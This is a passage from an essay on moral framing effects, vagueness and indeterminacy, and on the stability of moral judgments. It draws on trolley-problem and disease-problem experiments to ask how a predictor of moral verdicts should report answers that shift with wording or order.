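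Even if Kumar and Campbell are right, it's hard to see how their explanation supports two answers. A person who judges Switch and then Footbridge has considered the same two cases as a person who judges them in the opposite order. If the comparison is a good reason to think worse of Switch, it is a good reason for both of them, and the first person should revise their verdict on Switch. Consistency reasoning therefore favours whatever single answer people reach after comparing the cases.

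Researchers could test this by showing two groups both cases in opposite orders, then letting them change both verdicts. If the groups' verdicts converged, order had only affected how soon people noticed the reason. If the verdicts still differed, order would be influencing people in a way that the comparison doesn't justify. The closest evidence comes from Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who asked people about a general principle after they had judged the cases. Order affected philosophers' answers in the 2012 experiment but had no detectable effect in the 2015 one.

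### Two descriptions, two sets of reasons

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the most ambitious argument for separate answers. In *Frame It Again* (2020), he argues that a person can rationally value the same thing differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that both describe the same thing. Because the person hasn't misread either description, adding more facts won't remove the difference.

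His main example in *Against extensionality* (2022) is Agamemnon, the commander in Greek tragedy whose fleet can't sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. If *o* is that act, F₁ and F₂ are its two descriptions, and A is abandoning the expedition, he prefers F₁(*o*) to A, and A to F₂(*o*).

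This looks like a contradiction, because *o* seems to be both better and worse than A. Bermúdez replies that people prefer things for reasons and never compare bare outcomes, and that different descriptions bring out different reasons. An Agamemnon who saw only a religious duty, or only a murder, would understand his situation less well than one who saw both. Bermúdez thinks the same is true of many political disputes, such as when one side talks about gun control and the other about gun safety.

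If he is right, averaging answers across framings can hide important differences in what people were considering. If researchers asked one group whether Agamemnon may obey the goddess and another whether he may kill his child, the pooled figure would not show that the first group was thinking mainly about a commander's duties and the second mainly about a father's.

Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, object that Bermúdez confuses preferences about outcomes with preferences about *aspects* of outcomes. Agamemnon welcomes one aspect of the sacrifice and is horrified by another, but he still has to decide whether to go through with it. The objection seems especially strong for moral verdicts, because calling an act permissible is a judgment about the whole act, including the parts a particular description leaves out.

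Some evidence suggests that people's views about the aspects are steadier than their verdicts. In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh (2021) discusses experiments in which James Andow asked people whether the bystander's death *counts against* pushing him, rather than whether pushing is permissible. Changing the order of the cases, or replacing "you" with "Abigail", had little or no effect on the answers. In one experiment, only 72% agreed that the death counts against pushing. Dabbagh reran two of the experiments with measures to stop people from treating the statement as a verdict on the whole act, and agreement rose to about 90%. So people under different frames seem to recognise the same reasons but weigh them differently. That makes it harder to claim that they were answering different questions, although neither Andow nor Dabbagh compared "saved" with "die" in these experiments.

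Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, agree with Bermúdez's conclusion but would defend it differently. They suggest that someone like Agamemnon accepts two ways of ranking his options and has no further principle for settling conflicts between them. On this view, neither option is better overall, and he can choose differently under different descriptions without making a mistake. They also distinguish the words a person reads from how that person understands the problem. An experimenter controls only the words, so a framing effect may or may not come from seeing a new side of the case.

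This defence is more convincing, but it supports separate answers less than it first appears to. If neither option is better overall, the most important thing to tell a user is that the case has no settled answer, and the separate figures are supporting detail.

### Whether the disease problem is a case of this kind

Bermúdez himself regards the wording of the disease problem as merely priming a response, partly because people tend to back down once they see that the two versions are equivalent. McKenzie and colleagues question how often people do this, citing experiments by Deborah Frisch. Of the people who had answered the two versions differently, 69% in one experiment and only 47% in another said that the versions should be treated alike. McKenzie and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people rated how reasonable it is to answer the versions differently, on a scale from −3 to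 3. Those who had done so gave an average rating of 1.3, and everyone else gave 0.1. Reading arguments on both sides hardly changed these ratings.

These results show that many people don't regard their own reversal as a mistake, but they are weaker evidence that the reversal is not a mistake. People who have just contradicted themselves have an obvious motive to call the contradiction reasonable, and the figures from McKenzie and colleagues cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question.

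Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, looks for reasons that would justify the reversal. The "saved" wording suggests a starting point in which all 600 people will die. The safe programme then rescues 200 of them, and the gamble puts that rescue at risk. The "die" wording suggests a starting point in which all 600 are alive, so the safe programme looks like killing 400. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, so they could have a principled reason to choose differently under the two wordings.

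Żuradzki's own surveys give this explanation little support. Participants saw all four descriptions and rated each programme separately, and their ratings of how far the programmes would "harm" or "kill" many people did not differ significantly. Seeing the descriptions together may have hidden a difference, but the explanation depends on there being one. Participants did rate the gambles as fairer, presumably because everyone shares the same fate. But fairness can't explain the reversal, since the gamble is equally fair under both wordings. If anything, the fairness ratings run opposite to the choices, since participants thought the gamble fairest in its "saved" version, which most of Tversky and Kahneman's students turned down.

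### What the predictor would report

A framing-conditional predictor estimates P(*v* | *c*, *f*), the probability that someone gives verdict *v* on case *c* under frame *f*. It reports this probability for each frame and the spread between frames. The spread is 50 percentage points for the disease problem and 25 for Nadelhoffer and Feltz's question about Switch, in which the agent is either "you" or "John". Readers who want a single number can average the separate figures with any weights they choose, but they can't recover those figures from an average.

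A developer has to interpret the spread between the highest and lowest figures carefully, because it tends to grow with the number of framings, even if the framings make no difference. Suppose that half of people favour an option under every framing, and that 150 people answer each one. Chance alone would produce an average spread of about 5 points with two framings and about 13 points with ten. One solution is to use half of the respondents to find the framings with the highest and lowest figures, and the other half to measure the gap between them.

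Deciding which frames to include is harder. Two wordings, two option orders, two perspectives and the presence or absence of an earlier case already make 16 combinations. At 150 people each, a single case would need 2,400 respondents. No list could be complete either, because, as Sher and McKenzie point out, every meaningful statement has infinitely many logical equivalents. A cup that is a quarter full is also three-quarters empty, and twice as full as a cup that is an eighth full. A language model can make a prediction without a list by treating whatever the user writes as the frame. But to show how much the answer depends on that text, it still has to compare the text with other versions, which someone has to choose.

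The main objection to separate answers is that they leave the user to choose the frame. Users who already favour one option can quote the figure that supports it, and the rest are no closer to deciding.

Defenders have a good reply when the user's situation determines which frame applies. A person standing at the switch can look at the figure for "you", and a person judging John can look at the figure for "John". The user's situation doesn't determine whether "saved" or "die" applies, since 200 people will live and 400 will die either way. A user who has seen both figures has also seen both wordings, so neither figure describes people in their position. When McKenzie and colleagues gave people a slightly modified disease problem in both wordings, one after the other, 71% chose the safe programme under "saved" and 55% under "die", a much smaller gap than Tversky and Kahneman found between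 separate groups. To inform such a user, a predictor needs data from people who have read both versions.

Separate answers also make little sense for some frames. GPT-4o-mini said yes to pulling the lever more often when "Yes" came before "No" in the instructions, but nobody thinks the order changes the moral question. A predictor that gave each order its own answer would make a quirk of the judge look like a feature of the case. So a developer who prefers separate answers still has to decide which frames should get one, and that requires a view about which differences could matter morally.

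## The case for reporting that there is no settled answer

A user who sees both 72% and 22% can tell that wording affects judgments about the disease problem, but may still want to know which majority is right. Perhaps neither is. Some questions have no correct answer, and a predictor that supplies one misleads people into thinking that one exists.

The argument from unstable verdicts to indeterminacy has three premises and a conclusion:

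1. Competent judges, who know the facts of the case and understand the question, reverse their verdict when the frame changes.
2. Neither frame is a better guide to the case than the other.
3. Nothing else makes one of the verdicts correct, whether a further fact, a moral principle or the meaning of the words.
4. Therefore, neither verdict is determinately correct.

Experiments support premise 1 even for experts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2012 that changing the order of trolley cases shifted professional philosophers' verdicts at least as much as other people's. Premise 2 is plausible for the disease problem, since "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" each leave out half the outcome.

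The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Two equally trustworthy witnesses may disagree about the colour of a getaway car, but the car still had a colour. Likewise, people may contradict themselves under two equally good frames while one of their verdicts is correct. Premise 3 rules this out, but it nearly restates the conclusion, since if nothing makes either verdict correct, the case is indeterminate even if nobody ever changes their mind about it. Reversals matter only as evidence for premise 3, so the argument needs some reason to think that people reverse because nothing fixes the verdict.

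### Cases that competent speakers can judge either way

Theories of vagueness offer such a reason. A word is *vague* if it has *borderline cases*, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. In a row of bottles, each slightly more expensive than the last, bottle 50 might be a borderline case of "expensive". According to *Vagueness & Discourse Dynamics*, a competent speaker who is asked whether bottle 50 is expensive may say yes, say no or decline to answer.

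Shapiro (2006), in *Vagueness in Context*, builds a theory on this freedom. Whether a man counts as tall depends partly on whether the speaker is comparing him with accountants or with professional basketball players. But even after a conversation has settled the comparison, some men are still borderline, and a speaker can call them tall or not tall without misusing the word or getting a fact wrong. Shapiro calls this *open texture*, a term he borrows from Friedrich Waismann. He also thinks that what a vague word applies to can change during a conversation.

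Diana Raffman defends a similar view in her book *Unruly Words*. She distinguishes cases where a speaker must apply a word from cases where the speaker merely may. She also reports experimental evidence of *hysteresis*, in which the point where people switch from one word to another depends on where they started. Someone moving along a row of colour patches from blue to green may still call a patch "blue" that they would have called "green" if they had started from the other end. This is an order effect, but on Raffman's view neither answer is a mistake.

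If "permissible" is vague in the way "blue" is, some moral framing effects may be equally innocent. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later study, case order moved the average rating of Switch much more than that of Footbridge. This is only weak evidence of vagueness. It would be expected if Switch were a borderline case for many people and Footbridge were clearly wrong, but also if people held firmer views about Footbridge.

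The fact that competent people may judge a case either way doesn't show that neither verdict is correct. In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, Crispin Wright describes a borderline case as one where conflicting verdicts can both be beyond criticism, but he denies that such cases fall into a gap between true and false. A predictor based on Wright's view could report that people may reasonably give either verdict, which is a weaker claim than saying that neither is correct.

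### Vagueness about right and wrong

Moral words seem to have borderline cases too. *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (Schoenfield 2016) gives the example of Darryl, who is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and there seems to be no exact second at which looking away becomes wrong. *Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) imagines someone who can save either a friend or a group of strangers. It is permissible to save the friend instead of a few strangers, but not instead of very many, and Dougherty suggests that thirteen may be a borderline number. Wen gives a version closer to the trolley problem. Many people think it wrong to kill one person to save five but permissible to kill one to save a billion, and the answer seems vague somewhere in between.

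It is less clear that people are free to judge these cases either way, as Shapiro thinks they are with "tall". Schoenfield imagines a woman, Cheryl, agonising with her partner over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. A linguistic anthropologist arrives with survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". The couple analyse the data all night and conclude that the abortion is permissible. This would be a sensible way to find out whether a balding man counts as bald, but it seems an absurd way to settle a moral question.

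Schoenfield concludes that if moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, moral vagueness must be *ontic*, meaning that it lies in how things are and would remain even if people knew everything and spoke a perfect language. She rejects extending Raffman's view to morality because it would make the truth of a moral judgment depend largely on how the case struck the speaker at the time. In *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, Sud replies that someone who believes in objective moral truths can still trace the vagueness entirely to language. Wen also defends an account based on language.

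This dispute affects how much a reversal can show. On Shapiro's account, a case is borderline partly because competent speakers are free to go either way, so their reversals are direct evidence that it is borderline. On Schoenfield's account, everyone could agree about a borderline case or disagree about a clear one. Premise 3 could still be true of Darryl's thirty-second lapse, but a reversal would be at most indirect evidence for it.

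### Options on a par

Some hard cases don't look like borderline cases. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each seems better in some respects, and neither seems better overall. Most philosophers assume that if two things are comparable, the first must be better than the second, worse, or equally good. Chang argues for a fourth possibility, that they are *on a par*.

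She first shows that such things need not be equal. Suppose neither a career in law nor a career in philosophy seems better than the other, and the lawyer's salary then rises by $1,000. If the careers had been exactly equal, the improved legal career would now be better than the philosophical one. It doesn't seem to be, so they weren't equal. The same test works on the disease problem. Someone who thinks neither programme is better can consider a safe programme that saves 201 people instead of 200. If they still think neither is better, they didn't regard the original programmes as equally good.

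The remaining possibility is that the two things are incomparable. To rule this out, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly worse in one respect than the last, and ending with a hopeless one called Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. If one small step can't make comparable people incomparable, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

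Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits vagueness. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. Chang anticipates this objection and offers a test. If Herbert is borderline bald and someone has to classify him as "bald" or "not bald", tossing a coin is a good way to decide. It would be a bad way to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, because people who disagree about that can still give each other reasons.

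The test is harder to apply to moral cases. In *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, Dougherty (2016) observes that arbitrary choices are uncomfortable whenever they disadvantage other people, even if the case is merely borderline. People may therefore be reluctant to toss a coin over 600 lives because of the stakes rather than because the options are on a par.

If the two disease programmes are on a par, the question of which is better has a correct answer, which is that neither is. In that case, preferences reversed between the two groups of students because the experiment required them to pick one. A predictor should then report that neither programme is better, because "no settled answer" would be misleading.

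### A rule that leaves conflicts unranked

Economists have developed a formal rule for conflicting choices that doesn't depend on any of these theories. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, wanted to judge what is good for people from their choices alone, even when those choices vary with presentation. They use the term *ancillary condition* for a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outside evaluator doesn't regard as relevant, such as the order of the options. This is a frame. If C(X, d) is what a person would choose from a set of options X under frame d, then

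x ranks above y if and only if y is not in C(X, d), for every frame d and every set X that contains both x and y

Under this rule, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, the two are unranked.

Suppose that a woman considers the two disease programmes and a weaker one that is certain to save only 100 people. She gives the following answers:

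| Programmes on offer | Her choice under "saved" | Her choice under "die" | What the rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 200, or gamble | Save 200 | Gamble | No ranking |
| Save 200, or save 100 | Save 200 | Save 200 | Save 200 ranks above save 100 |
| Gamble, or save 100 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble ranks above save 100 |
| All three | Save 200 | Gamble | Consistent with the rankings above |

Her answers conflict on whether the safe programme is better than the gamble, but she always ranks both above saving 100. A predictor using the rule would report that both are better than saving 100 and would not rank them against each other. For verdicts on a single act, it would report "permissible" only if she did not answer "impermissible" under any frame.

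Bernheim and Rangel prove that if a person would choose an option from a set under any of the included frames, the rule ranks nothing in that set above it. They also prove that no other rule with this property gives more rankings. If the data cover every finite set of options, the rankings cannot form a cycle, with *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*. Data that cover only pairs don't guarantee this.

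However, the word "never" makes the rule fragile. Adding a frame can remove rankings but can't create them, so one odd wording can leave a gap in the ranking. Random variation between repeated answers can do the same. If a judge gives a stray answer 5% of the time and answers once under each of ten frames, the chance of at least one stray answer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer would need to repeat the questions and allow for some noise.

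The rule also depends on which frames count. Bernheim and Rangel allow an evaluator to exclude a frame, but prefer to see evidence that the person misunderstood the options under it. In their example, American visitors to Britain look the wrong way before crossing the road, so stepping in front of a car doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. On the same grounds, a developer could exclude an answer to the disease problem from someone who took "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200.

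A developer might instead show the woman her conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by. Bernheim and Rangel object that this is simply another choice in another frame, and that treating it as decisive is arbitrary. Their objection is reasonable for a method based on choices alone, but it is less convincing for moral verdicts, because someone who has seen both wordings has noticed something that a person who saw only one may have missed.

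Most importantly, an unranked pair of options isn't necessarily indeterminate. Bernheim and Rangel treat a conflict as ambiguous guidance and try to avoid claims about what explains it. The woman's answers don't show whether she prefers the safe programme, let alone whether it is morally better. Premise 3 requires that *nothing* settles the matter, but the rule establishes only that her answers don't.

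### A hidden answer, or a bad judge

*Epistemicists* deny premise 3. They hold that every borderline statement is either true or false, but that people can't find out which. Williamson, the best-known defender of the view, describes borderline cases as cases of unavoidable ignorance. Suppose that a man is bald if he has fewer than 3,832 hairs. Someone who guessed this number would be right but wouldn't know it. If people had used "bald" slightly differently, the limit might have been 3,831, and the guesser could easily have still said 3,832 and been wrong.

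Schoenfield argues that this explanation fails for moral words. If the limit depended on how people talk, Cheryl could in principle find out from the anthropologist's data whether the abortion is permissible. But epistemicists could explain the ignorance differently. Dougherty points out that if "orangutan" names a real division in nature, it may have a sharp boundary that biologists can never locate, whatever people say about apes. If right and wrong are also part of the structure of the world, they could have sharp boundaries that nobody can find.

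Epistemicism and vagueness explain reversals equally well. People near a boundary they can't locate will have little to go on, so a word like "die" could easily move them across it. Chang's main reply is that people often don't feel ignorant. In one of her examples, an appointments committee studies two philosophers' work closely and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Its members have evidence that neither is better, so they aren't merely unsure who is. Her point is fair for careful comparisons, but the disease problem offers no such evidence, because the students couldn't answer "neither".

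The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong instead infers from reversals that the people making the judgments are unreliable. In a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Framing Effects*, he argues that anyone who knows about framing effects can reasonably regard moral intuitions as quite likely to be mistaken, and should extend that doubt to each particular intuition. He concludes that no moral intuition is justified unless the person can support it by inference from something else. Experiments have to establish how unreliable people's verdicts are, but his interpretation is natural if, as McDonald and colleagues reason, at least one of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong.

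Sinnott-Armstrong's reading depends on the assumption that the act has a correct verdict, contrary to premise 3. If the act is a borderline case that people may judge either way, a reversal need not involve an error. So we can't tell from a reversal alone whether his reading or premise 3 is right. Both could be partly right, since people may judge badly even in a case that has no correct verdict.

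A reversal can still be evidence of indeterminacy if framing changes verdicts more often in indeterminate cases than in determinate ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 cases are indeterminate, and that framing reverses 60% of those and 30% of the other 80. That makes 12 reversals in indeterminate cases and 24 in determinate ones, so a reversal raises the chance that a case is indeterminate from 20% to 33% (12 of 36). If the two rates were the same, a reversal wouldn't change the chance at all. These rates are hypothetical, and finding the real ones requires empirical tests.

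### Reversal without indeterminacy, and indeterminacy without reversal

Some reversals clearly occur in cases that have a correct answer. Suppose one programme is certain to save 210 of the 600 people and another is certain to save 200. If a text describes them as "210 saved" and "200 saved", everyone will choose the first. If it describes them as "390 die" and "200 saved", some people may choose the second. Their verdict has reversed, even though the first programme saves ten more people under either description. In the original problem, anyone who thinks the "saved" version of the safe programme is better than the "die" version is also wrong, because the wording doesn't change how many people live.

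Arithmetic shows that the answer to the disease problem must be the same under both wordings, but not whether the safe programme is better than the gamble. The problem therefore remains a candidate for indeterminacy, unlike the choice between saving 210 people and saving 200.

Verdicts can also be stable when a case is indeterminate. Dougherty's article on convention describes a neighbourhood where it is indeterminate whether a noisy party may last until midnight. One host stops at midnight, others copy her, and eventually everyone does. If all the neighbours come to accept this rule, and know that the others accept it too, Dougherty thinks parties until midnight become permissible, because the neighbours have given up their right to complain. If they only put up with the parties grudgingly, the practice is just as regular, but it is still indeterminate whether the parties are permissible.

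A convention can even produce unanimous verdicts without settling the moral question. Dougherty assumes that at some stage of pregnancy it is indeterminate whether a foetus is a person, and therefore whether abortion is permissible. A community could adopt a time limit within that stage and teach it so thoroughly that everyone called earlier abortions permissible, whatever the wording or order of the questions. On Dougherty's view, the permissibility of abortions during that stage would remain indeterminate, because people can't give up claims on behalf of a foetus as neighbours can give up their own claims to a quiet night. A test based on framing would show perfect agreement and fail to detect the indeterminacy.

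### What the predictor would report

The predictor would give a verdict where the frames agree and mark a gap where they don't. For a group of people, "never" is too strict a standard, since 28% of the students chose the gamble even under the "saved" wording. A developer could compare the majority or the average rating under each frame instead. For results from the earlier experiments, that would give:

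| Case | Change of frame | Results | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem | "Saved" or "die" | 72% and 22% choose the safe programme | Gap |
| Switch | Agent is "you" or "John" | 65% and 90% say permissible | Permissible |
| Switch | Judged first, or after a pushing or dropping case | 3.2 and 4.2, where 4 is neutral | Gap |
| Footbridge | Judged first or later | 5.5 and 5.2, where 4 is neutral | Morally bad |

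Switch gets a verdict in one row and a gap in another, so a predictor that included both changes of frame would have to report a gap. Whether it reports a gap also depends heavily on the cut-off. Changing "you" to "John" moved the figure by 25 percentage points without creating a gap, but a difference of only 2 points would have created one if 51% had approved under one frame and 49% under the other.

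Adding a category such as "nearly settled" would only create more boundaries to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about truth, noting that a buffer zone between true and false still leaves a line between the true and the buffer. So a developer should publish the cut-off and show the underlying figures wherever it reports no settled answer.

A predictor still benefits from being able to leave a question open. The mathematician Émile Borel thought that asking whether something is a heap was a bad question if the answer had to be yes or no, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Every question put to a predictor is bad in this sense if the predictor must answer either "permissible" or "wrong".

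Conflicting answers justify reporting that people's verdicts on this case depend on how it is presented, but reporting that the case has no settled answer requires some independent support for premise 3. A series like Darryl's would provide such support, because the relevant quantity changes gradually and no principle picks out a cut-off.

It matters to the person asking whether a question has no answer or people's verdicts on it merely vary with the wording. A neighbour who learns only that verdicts about midnight parties vary in this way has reason to look for an argument that would settle the question. But if the question has no answer, more argument won't help, and the neighbours would do better to meet and agree on a time.

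## How far people's verdicts move, and whether a settled view lies beneath

The disease problem is famous partly because its effect is so large, which makes it a poor guide to how far framing usually moves moral verdicts. Experiments on many scenarios are a better guide, but most of them compare groups, and a difference between groups doesn't show whether each person has a settled view that the framing disturbs. To find that out, researchers have to ask the same people about the same case more than once.

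### The usual size of the effect

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that each compared a positive description of a moral scenario (such as lives saved) with a negative one (such as lives lost). The experiments used different scales, so the team converted each result to *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread. Across the between-subjects experiments, *d* was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.57.

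If people's leanings on a case follow a bell curve and everyone above a certain point says yes, a *d* of 0.50 is enough to raise the share saying yes from 40% to 60%. In the original disease problem, reframing the options raised the share choosing the safe programme from 22% to 72%, which is equivalent to a *d* well above 1. The average across all the experiments in the pool that used the problem unmodified was only 0.55, so the first result was unusually large.

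The effect averaged 0.46 in other scenarios. It was about the same size whether or not someone's life was at stake, and whether or not the participants were students. But results varied much more between experiments than chance would explain, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular case.

The average is probably also too high. A small experiment reaches statistical significance only if it finds a large effect, and journals prefer significant results. When McDonald and colleagues plotted the published results by effect size and precision, small experiments with small effects were mostly missing, and a suspicious number of results lay at the usual threshold for significance. They added 93 hypothetical results to make the plot symmetrical, which lowered *d* to 0.22. On the bell-curve conversion, an effect of that size would move a verdict from 46% to 54%.

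This correction is rough because it assumes that unpublished results explain the whole imbalance, when small experiments may also have used stronger framings. Even the lower figure is enough to reverse the majority on a closely divided case. On a case where 90% of people already agree, it would move the share who agree by only about 4 percentage points.

### Philosophers are no steadier

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, did not find that people who study moral cases for a living shift their answers less than others do, either in trolley cases or in two other kinds of moral scenario. This is evidence against the idea that people's answers shift because they have never thought about such cases.

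In their 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for anything that might protect people from framing and order effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case instead of 49.

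Everyone rated Switch and either Push or *Drop*, in which the agent pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor. They then chose between a safe programme and a gamble in two problems modelled on the disease problem. The figures below for the gamble come from the problem each person saw first.

| What people did | One frame | Other frame |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers choosing the gamble | "Saved": 32% | "Die": 79% |
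| Non-philosophers choosing the gamble | "Saved": 43% | "Die": 83% |
| Everyone giving Push and Switch the same rating | Switch first: 24% | Push first: 45% |
| Everyone giving Drop and Switch the same rating | Switch first: 46% | Drop first: 70% |

The wording shifted philosophers' verdicts by 47 percentage points and everyone else's by 40, a difference that chance could easily explain. Philosophers use pairs of cases like Push and Switch to test whether killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. People who rate both cases the same apparently see no difference between them, and almost twice as many people did so when Push came first.

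Extra time to reflect reduced neither the order effects nor the wording effects. The order effects were also no smaller among the roughly 40% of philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem before the experiment, or among the 20% who claimed expertise on it. When Switch came second, the share who gave the two trolley cases the same rating rose from 26% to 56% among professors specialising in ethics, and from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. This comparison included only 99 specialists, so it is weak evidence that specialists are more affected, but it doesn't suggest that they are less affected.

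The reports of stable opinions are open to doubt because people gave them after judging the cases. People can also hold a stable general principle even when their ratings of particular cases shift. Philosophers endorsed the principle that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect at almost the same rate whichever case came first (59% and 62%). But the choice of example changed their view of another principle. After seeing Drop, 32% of philosophers said that harming one person to help several is morally better if done face to face, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push.

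Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann found slightly more support for expertise in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), which tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of the biases too, but had a slight advantage over the laypeople in some cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also still suspect that enough expertise makes a difference. They doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to develop the trolley problem, would rate Push and Switch alike in one order and differently in the other. But a developer who wants steadier verdicts can't get them just by hiring philosophers, because none of the credentials Schwitzgebel and Cushman checked predicted resistance to framing.

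### When a frame pushes people in opposite directions

In Nadelhoffer and Feltz's experiment on Switch, more people approved when the agent was "John" than when it was "you". Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich tried the same change of perspective on both philosophers and non-philosophers. One of their cases was Bernard Williams's story of Jim, a traveller who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Demaree-Cotton tabulates the share who said that the agent is morally *obligated* to shoot:

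| Group | Agent is "you" | Agent is "Jim" |
|---|---|---|
| Non-philosophers | 19% | 53% |
| Philosophers | 36% | 9% |

Perspective strongly affected both groups' verdicts, but in opposite directions. Non-philosophers demanded more of Jim than of themselves, while philosophers did the reverse. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the share making the demand would be about 28% for "you" and 31% for "Jim". A predictor trained on that sample would give perspective almost no weight, even though it shifted one group's verdicts by 34 points and the other's by 27.

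This also counts against estimates of the settled share that assume a frame moves everyone in the same direction. That assumption may be reasonable for the "saved" and "die" wordings, but it clearly fails here. Opposite shifts can also cancel out between individuals in the same group, just as they can between groups.

### The same people under both frames

Few experiments have tested the same people under both frames. In *Moral framing effects within subjects* (2021), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did this for four kinds of moral framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. *Moral preference reversals* reports that the ranking of two killings reverses when they are rated side by side instead of separately, even when the same people give both sets of ratings.

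McDonald and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.67 in within-subjects experiments. This average isn't comparable with the between-subjects one, so the gap between them doesn't show that framing has more effect when people see both versions. The within-subjects *d* divides the average change by how much that change varies from person to person, while the between-subjects *d* divides by how much the answers themselves vary. If everyone's answer moved by nearly the same small amount, the within-subjects *d* would be very large.

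Researchers can't tell whether a person has a settled view just by asking them a question under both frames. Someone who says "permissible" under one frame and "wrong" under the other might have changed their answer even if the frame had stayed the same, so researchers also have to repeat the question under the same frame.

### Asking again a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people whether, in each of six dilemmas, the agent should sacrifice one person to save others, and asked them again six to eight days later. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times, and only the characters' names changed. Answers ran from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not).

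On average, 14% of answers crossed the midpoint, so that "should" became "should not" or the reverse. The share ranged from 8% for a case in which a surgeon could kill a patient for his organs to 20% for a case resembling Switch, in which the agent can divert poison gas from five workers to one. Another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. In all, about a quarter of answers changed between "should", "should not" and "neither", though the frame stayed the same.

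The answers that crossed the midpoint moved by 3.6 points on average. A person can cross by moving only 2 points, from 3 to 5, so many of these people had gone from a fairly clear yes to a fairly clear no, which means that people can give clear answers even when their views are unsettled.

A 14% reversal rate could mean that a few people change their minds often or that most people do so occasionally. The distribution of reversals helps distinguish the two. The last column of the table shows the distribution that would result if everyone were equally likely to reverse on any given dilemma.

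| Dilemmas on which a person reversed | Observed | Expected if everyone is equally changeable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 41% |
| One | 33% | 40% |
| Two | 16% | 16% |
| Three or more | 5% | 4% |

The two columns are close, so most of the instability doesn't come from a small group of unusually fickle people. A developer couldn't remove much of it by screening them out.

Reflection during the week between rounds probably doesn't explain most of the changed verdicts. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested this by asking a third time and got usable answers from 241 people. If the changes came from reasoning, the new verdicts should have lasted. Instead, people who had reversed on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing on it again. Only 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any dilemma, and they accounted for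 about 19% of the reversals, though people don't always know why they changed an answer.

A simple model fits the main figures. Suppose that 72% of the people judging a dilemma have a firm view and the other 28% answer at random. Half of the random group would reverse in any given week, which makes 14% overall, and half of those who had reversed once would reverse again. The average person would then have no settled view on one or two of the six dilemmas. The model is surely too simple, because people can be more or less settled, but it shows that a reversal rate of 14% doesn't mean that 86% of verdicts are settled, since some people will repeat an unsettled answer by chance.

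A person's answer to a single dilemma is not a reliable guide to their morality. Psychologists sometimes use one dilemma to measure whether a person is a utilitarian, someone who thinks the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that about one person in seven would test one way one week and the other way the next. The labels used to train a model to predict moral verdicts would be unstable in the same way.

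### Easy and hard choices about kidneys

Repeating a case more times can show how unsettled a particular person is about it. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life the transplant would add, how long they had waited and how many people depended on them. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled.

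The main results come from the larger of two experiments, with 52 participants. When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial comparisons, they did so only 86% to 88% of the time. Across both experiments, Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed about 10–18% of their answers to controversial comparisons.

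This measure counts how often a person departs from their usual answer, so it understates repeat noise. Someone who chooses Patient A nine times out of ten departs from her usual answer 10% of the time, but two of her answers picked at random will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). For the controversial comparisons in the larger experiment, repeat noise is roughly a fifth. Some of that may be a framing effect, because the layout also changed.

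On controversial comparisons, some people gave the same answer every time, while others chose each patient equally often. Only 5 of the 52 people were consistent on all six repeated comparisons.

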